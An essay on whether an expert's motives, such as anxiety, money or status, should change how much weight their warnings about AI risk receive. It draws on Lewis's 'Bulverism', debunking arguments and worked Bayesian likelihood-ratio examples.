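Evans moved from people's motives to doubts about the danger itself. That step is often a mistake, though a motive can be a good reason to believe someone less. Suppose a worried person checks her old predictions and finds that she expected disaster too soon every time. She has good reason to distrust her forecasts, but this doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

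### Bulver's mistake

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the mistake of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining how they came to believe it. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he could always do this instead of refuting an opponent. Lewis insisted that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain how they came to be wrong. Meynell (2020), in *Echoes from Eternity 10. Introducing Ezekiel Bulver by C. S. Lewis*, finds Bulver "in rude health" in an age of shaming people on Twitter.

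Evans isn't a pure Bulverist, because he compares the argument for worrying to Pascal's mugging before he mentions narcissism. But if that comparison fails, the charge of narcissism can't replace it as an objection to the argument.

Treating a belief's origin as proof that the belief is true or false is a broader error that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. According to Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. Her best example is from about 2,500 years ago, when the Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He meant that the Greeks imagined human-looking gods only because they were human. Even if he was right, the gods could still look like people. A belief's origin proves it true or false only in odd cases, such as when someone learned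 the belief from an all-knowing being who always lies.

The Nazis committed this fallacy when they condemned theories for their "Jewish origin", including those of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul. There he wrote a book that distinguished between where a theory came from and whether anyone has good reason to accept it. Srinivasan thinks he drew the distinction partly to answer the Nazis.

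People can commit the same fallacy by treating an admirable motive as evidence that a belief is true. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is not evidence that his forecasts are accurate, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a list of reasons not to worry about superintelligence, includes the "ulterior motives" of people who warn about it. It suggests that some of them may want a substitute for God, a feeling of significance or an excuse not to plan for old age. The list includes these motives, along with the possible limits of computer hardware, among the reasons to think that superintelligence is not coming. But people's motives for warning about superintelligence don't affect whether engineers can build it. At most, these motives support the list's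 more careful conclusion that we shouldn't take these people's arguments at face value.

### The debunking argument

Lewis's rule is too strict for some cases. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova imagines learning that someone hypnotised her into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine. She should start to doubt the belief right away, even though she has learned nothing new about Maine.

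Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Applied to someone who worries about AI, it runs like this:

1. She believes that AI will probably cause a catastrophe because she is anxious.
2. Her anxiety would have led her to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. She has no other good grounds for believing it.
4. Therefore, she is not justified in believing it.

The conclusion is about her, and somebody else may have excellent grounds for the same belief.

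The second premise matters because every belief has causes, and many of them give no reason to doubt the belief. The philosopher Roger White opens *You just believe that because* (2010) with his belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. That memory both causes and justifies his belief, since parents usually give the name to boys. Similarly, "Bengio worries because he saw what ChatGPT could do" explains his worry without discrediting it.

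Critics usually leave out the third premise. Suppose a woman saw a film about killer robots when she was twelve, has dreaded them ever since, and has never read an argument about AI. If she learns that the film caused her belief, she has nothing left to support it, and the debunking argument succeeds. Now suppose the film led her to read Russell's book, and she can explain why a machine might resist being switched off. The film still caused her interest, but the critic now has to show what is wrong with her explanation. If her dread makes the explanation seem stronger to her than it is, the debunking argument partly succeeds, and she should hold the belief less confidently.

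### Possible errors and probable ones

A worried person could reply that anybody might be biased, including her critics, so the mere possibility of bias is no reason to change her mind. Vavova agrees that a mere possibility is not enough. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video, read data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half of the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data. Each participant now has a 50 per cent chance of having been misled. The experimenters might have been misled too, but they have no particular reason to think so.

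A participant can't answer, "Pet therapy does work, so I was lucky enough to see the other video," because she would be relying on the judgement that is in doubt. Vavova's rule is that you should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments that led you to it.

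Vavova does not require people to prove they are reliable before they believe anything. White had objected that such a demand would lead to scepticism about almost everything, because nobody can prove from scratch that she isn't dreaming. He also thought that learning of an irrelevant influence matters only because it reveals disagreement with other sensible people. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole country, nobody there would disagree, but citizens who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs.

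By this standard, Evans pointed out only a possible error, because he gave worried people no particular reason to think narcissism had affected their judgement. A study that followed people for years and found that the anxious ones regularly overestimated dangers would be much more like the experimenters' message about the videos.

Upbringing and education are harder cases. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth that Harvard graduates tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova thinks this should have shaken his confidence in his own view if he had no independent reason to think Oxford the better guide. He would have had such a reason if Harvard's leading philosopher had been so charismatic that students copied his opinions,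 while Oxford's was dull.

Someone who joined an AI safety reading group as a student is in a similar position if an equally able friend joined a machine-learning laboratory and became a sceptic. She can't say she was lucky to join the group that was right about AI, but she could say, if it is true, that her group invited critics to speak and the laboratory never discussed the question.

Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can work even this well. In her view, their best hope is the principle that you don't know something if you could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. But people can disagree about what counts as the same way. A critic may say that the student's method was to believe whatever her friends believed, which would have made her a sceptic in the laboratory. The student will say that she followed a good argument. To reject her description, the critic has to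 assume that the argument isn't good, which is what he set out to show.

Srinivasan adds that the critic's own principles depend on where he was educated. According to the magazine Chronicles, Lewis made a similar point against followers of Freud and Marx, who held that psychological complexes or class prejudice distort everyone's claims to truth. He asked how they had escaped the distortion themselves.

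But Srinivasan does not think a person can simply forget the matter. If the student keeps her belief, she has to accept that she was lucky in her friends, which is uncomfortable to claim when the other group could claim it too. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors* that an irrelevant influence can give someone a reason to act on her doubts even when it is not enough to make her drop the belief. The student could, for example, ask her friend at the laboratory to go through the argument with her.

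### How much a warning should count

A listener has a simpler problem than the believer, because she only needs to know how much to trust what she hears. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, and then learns that an expert has warned of it. She believes there was an 80 per cent chance that this expert would warn if the danger were real, and a 10 per cent chance if it were not.

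The warning is therefore eight times as probable if the danger is real. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and the listener multiplies her original odds by it:

odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.89, or a probability of about 47 per cent

Now suppose she discovers that the expert is a very nervous man, who would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5:

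odds = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.17, or a probability of about 14 per cent

If the listener had raised her estimate to 47 per cent, she should lower it to 14. But she has no reason to go below her original 10 per cent, because the warning is still slightly more likely if the danger is real. Even if the expert would give the same warning whatever the facts, the ratio would be 1 and she should disregard the warning and stay at 10 per cent, because his anxiety is not evidence that AI is safe.

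The listener may also be unsure whether the expert is nervous, because people often misjudge one another's motives. If she thinks there is an even chance that he is, she should average the two sets of figures. He would then warn with probability 0.85 if the danger were real and 0.35 if it were not, and his warning should raise her estimate to about 21 per cent. An unproven motive should therefore still affect how much weight she gives his warning, though less than a proven one would.

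A nervous expert tells the listener much more by staying calm than by giving a warning. If the expert in the first example gives no warning, the listener's estimate should fall from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. If the nervous expert gives none, it should fall nearly as far, to about 2.7 per cent. The same reasoning applies to sceptics. An investor who would call AI safe in any case adds little by saying so, but people should pay attention if he starts to worry.

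### Ten witnesses with one motive

Suppose a listener starts with an estimate of 10 per cent and hears warnings from ten nervous experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the experts' mistakes are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get about 58, which raises her estimate to 86 per cent. But if all ten are reacting to the same frightening news story, so that whatever makes one of them warn makes them all warn, the other nine warnings add nothing to the first, and her estimate should rise only to 14 per cent.

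Real groups fall somewhere in between. Ten employees who own shares in the same company have a motive in common, but they see different evidence and have different temperaments.

Unanimous warnings can even be weaker evidence than nearly unanimous ones. Suppose the ten employees are either all reliable independent experts, like the first one above, or all people whose shares would lead them to warn whether or not the danger was real. The listener thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If all ten warn, her estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent, because ten reliable experts would all warn only about one time in nine even if the danger were real, while ten people with shares to protect would always do so. If nine warned and one did not, she could rule out the shared motive, and the nine warnings would be overwhelming evidence. An open letter can't give her this evidence, because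 it doesn't list the people who refused to sign.

Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people with different interests. If a researcher whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous gives the same warning as an executive who would lose money by admitting the danger, no single financial motive explains both warnings. But the two may not have reached their views independently, since both could have read the same book.

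### What each motive would distort

A motive can affect some of an expert's claims and not others. This table shows how each of the four motives would probably distort what an expert says, judging by how that motive is supposed to work.

| Motive | Stated probability | Choice of topic | Public emphasis | Willingness to retract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Higher or lower, depending on who pays | Whatever attracts funding | Strong: stresses what helps the employer | Low while the income depends on the claim |
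| Status | Higher if the audience admires warnings, lower if it mocks them | Whatever the person's circle respects | Strong: favours dramatic statements | Low, unless a change of mind would also win praise |
| Anxiety | Higher, and for other dangers too | Frightening subjects, or none of them | Weak: the worry is much the same in private | Low: fear may attach itself to a new scenario |
| Enthusiasm | Slowly higher, as the idea becomes familiar | Strange and intricate problems | Neglects dull dangers | Low while the idea is exciting, higher when a better one comes along |

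Suppose a researcher chose AI safety because it was more fun than working on malaria. Her choice is weak evidence about which problem is worse, but she may still give an honest probability of an AI catastrophe. Anxiety is a bigger concern for anyone relying on that estimate, because it could raise the number without her noticing.

Money and status would mostly distort what people say in public. Ng gives an example in The Batch of a company that tells customers its competitors' AI is dangerous and its own will be safe. Its executives could describe real risks accurately and still mislead people by mentioning only the dangers of rival products. A listener can partly correct for this by finding out what the same people say in anonymous surveys or after they leave the company.

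People's later statements are less useful if they refuse to retract earlier ones. If an expert would repeat her warning whatever researchers discovered, a listener who heard it in 2016 learns nothing new from hearing it again in 2026. The same is true of a sceptic who would never admit he was wrong.

### Arguments a listener can check

Lewis's example of a belief that requires no trust is a man's claim that he has plenty of money in the bank. Studying the man's psychology won't show whether this is wishful thinking. Someone has to go through his accounts and do the sum. His wishes matter only if he got the sum wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

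Anyone can check some parts of the case for worrying about AI, as they could check the sum. For example, they can consider for themselves whether a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, so it doesn't matter whether Bostrom enjoyed thinking of such an argument. Other parts depend on trusting the speaker, like the man's claim about what is in his account. When Coxon said that senior researchers are more frightened in private than in public, outsiders had to decide whether to believe him, so it was reasonable to ask about his shares.

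Most people need to trust someone even when they can follow the argument. A reader may find each step convincing without knowing that the writer left out the best objection. She also can't repeat the tests that AI companies run on unreleased models. The stated probability is the hardest part to check, since an expert who says 20 per cent can rarely show all the judgements behind it.

### When it is fair to mention a bias

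The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that accusations of bias usually do more harm than good. One reason is that a critic can find a bias behind any opinion. People might support a colony on the Moon because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology. Each side notices the other's biases and thinks its own are unimportant. In one study, a video on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was meant to be neutral, but supporters of each side thought it favoured the other.

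Alexander also notes that the people with the most at stake may know the most. If a king and a Jewish subject debate whether to expel all the Jews from England, the subject has much more at stake, but it would be terrible to discount his opinion for that reason. The staff of AI companies are also among the people with the most to gain or lose, and among the few who have seen the newest systems.

Finally, the accused person can rarely act on the accusation. Alexander imagines someone asking whether he holds an opinion only because of the liberal Jewish milieu he grew up in. He examines the opinion and it still seems right, so he doesn't know whether to drop it, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person of something similar.

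There is nevertheless a strong case for bias arguments. A retired teacher deciding whether to support a law on AI can't spend a year studying the subject. Nor can she rely only on how good an argument seems to her, because a skilled speaker can make almost any position sound convincing. Learning that a speaker would have said the same thing whatever the facts may be the most useful thing she can do in an evening. Lewis would have her prove the speaker wrong first, which she can't do. In the earlier example, a listener who politely ignored the expert's anxiety would have put the probability at 47 per cent when it should have been 14.

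This defence works only if she applies it to both sides and has some idea how much the motive changes what a person says. Alexander thinks it is fair to mention a bias that is surprising news, such as a drug's manufacturer having paid for the study of the drug. Ng's allegation that a prominent backer of the California bill had a conflict of interest qualifies if it is true and readers did not already know it. Evans's charge of narcissism does not qualify, because it gives readers no fact they could look up.

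Alexander also accepts an argument from bias when someone has measured the bias, or when a less biased source could avoid it. A critic could count how many published forecasts of AI catastrophe come from people who depend on the same few donors. Finding a less biased source would be harder, since many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

He most favours people looking for their own biases, because they know more about themselves and are less likely to invent a fault just to win. He suspects he is biased against communism because some communists treated him badly, so he reads more communist books. Someone who worries about AI and suspects she is merely anxious could likewise look for the best sceptical arguments.

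One of Alexander's readers suggested a way to make accusing other people of bias more useful too. The reader thought bias mainly makes people miss or undervalue some of the evidence, so a critic should name that evidence and say where to find it. For example, a sceptic could tell a worried engineer that she seems to read only safety researchers, and send her the best reply to them that he knows, instead of telling her that she is in love with a clever idea.
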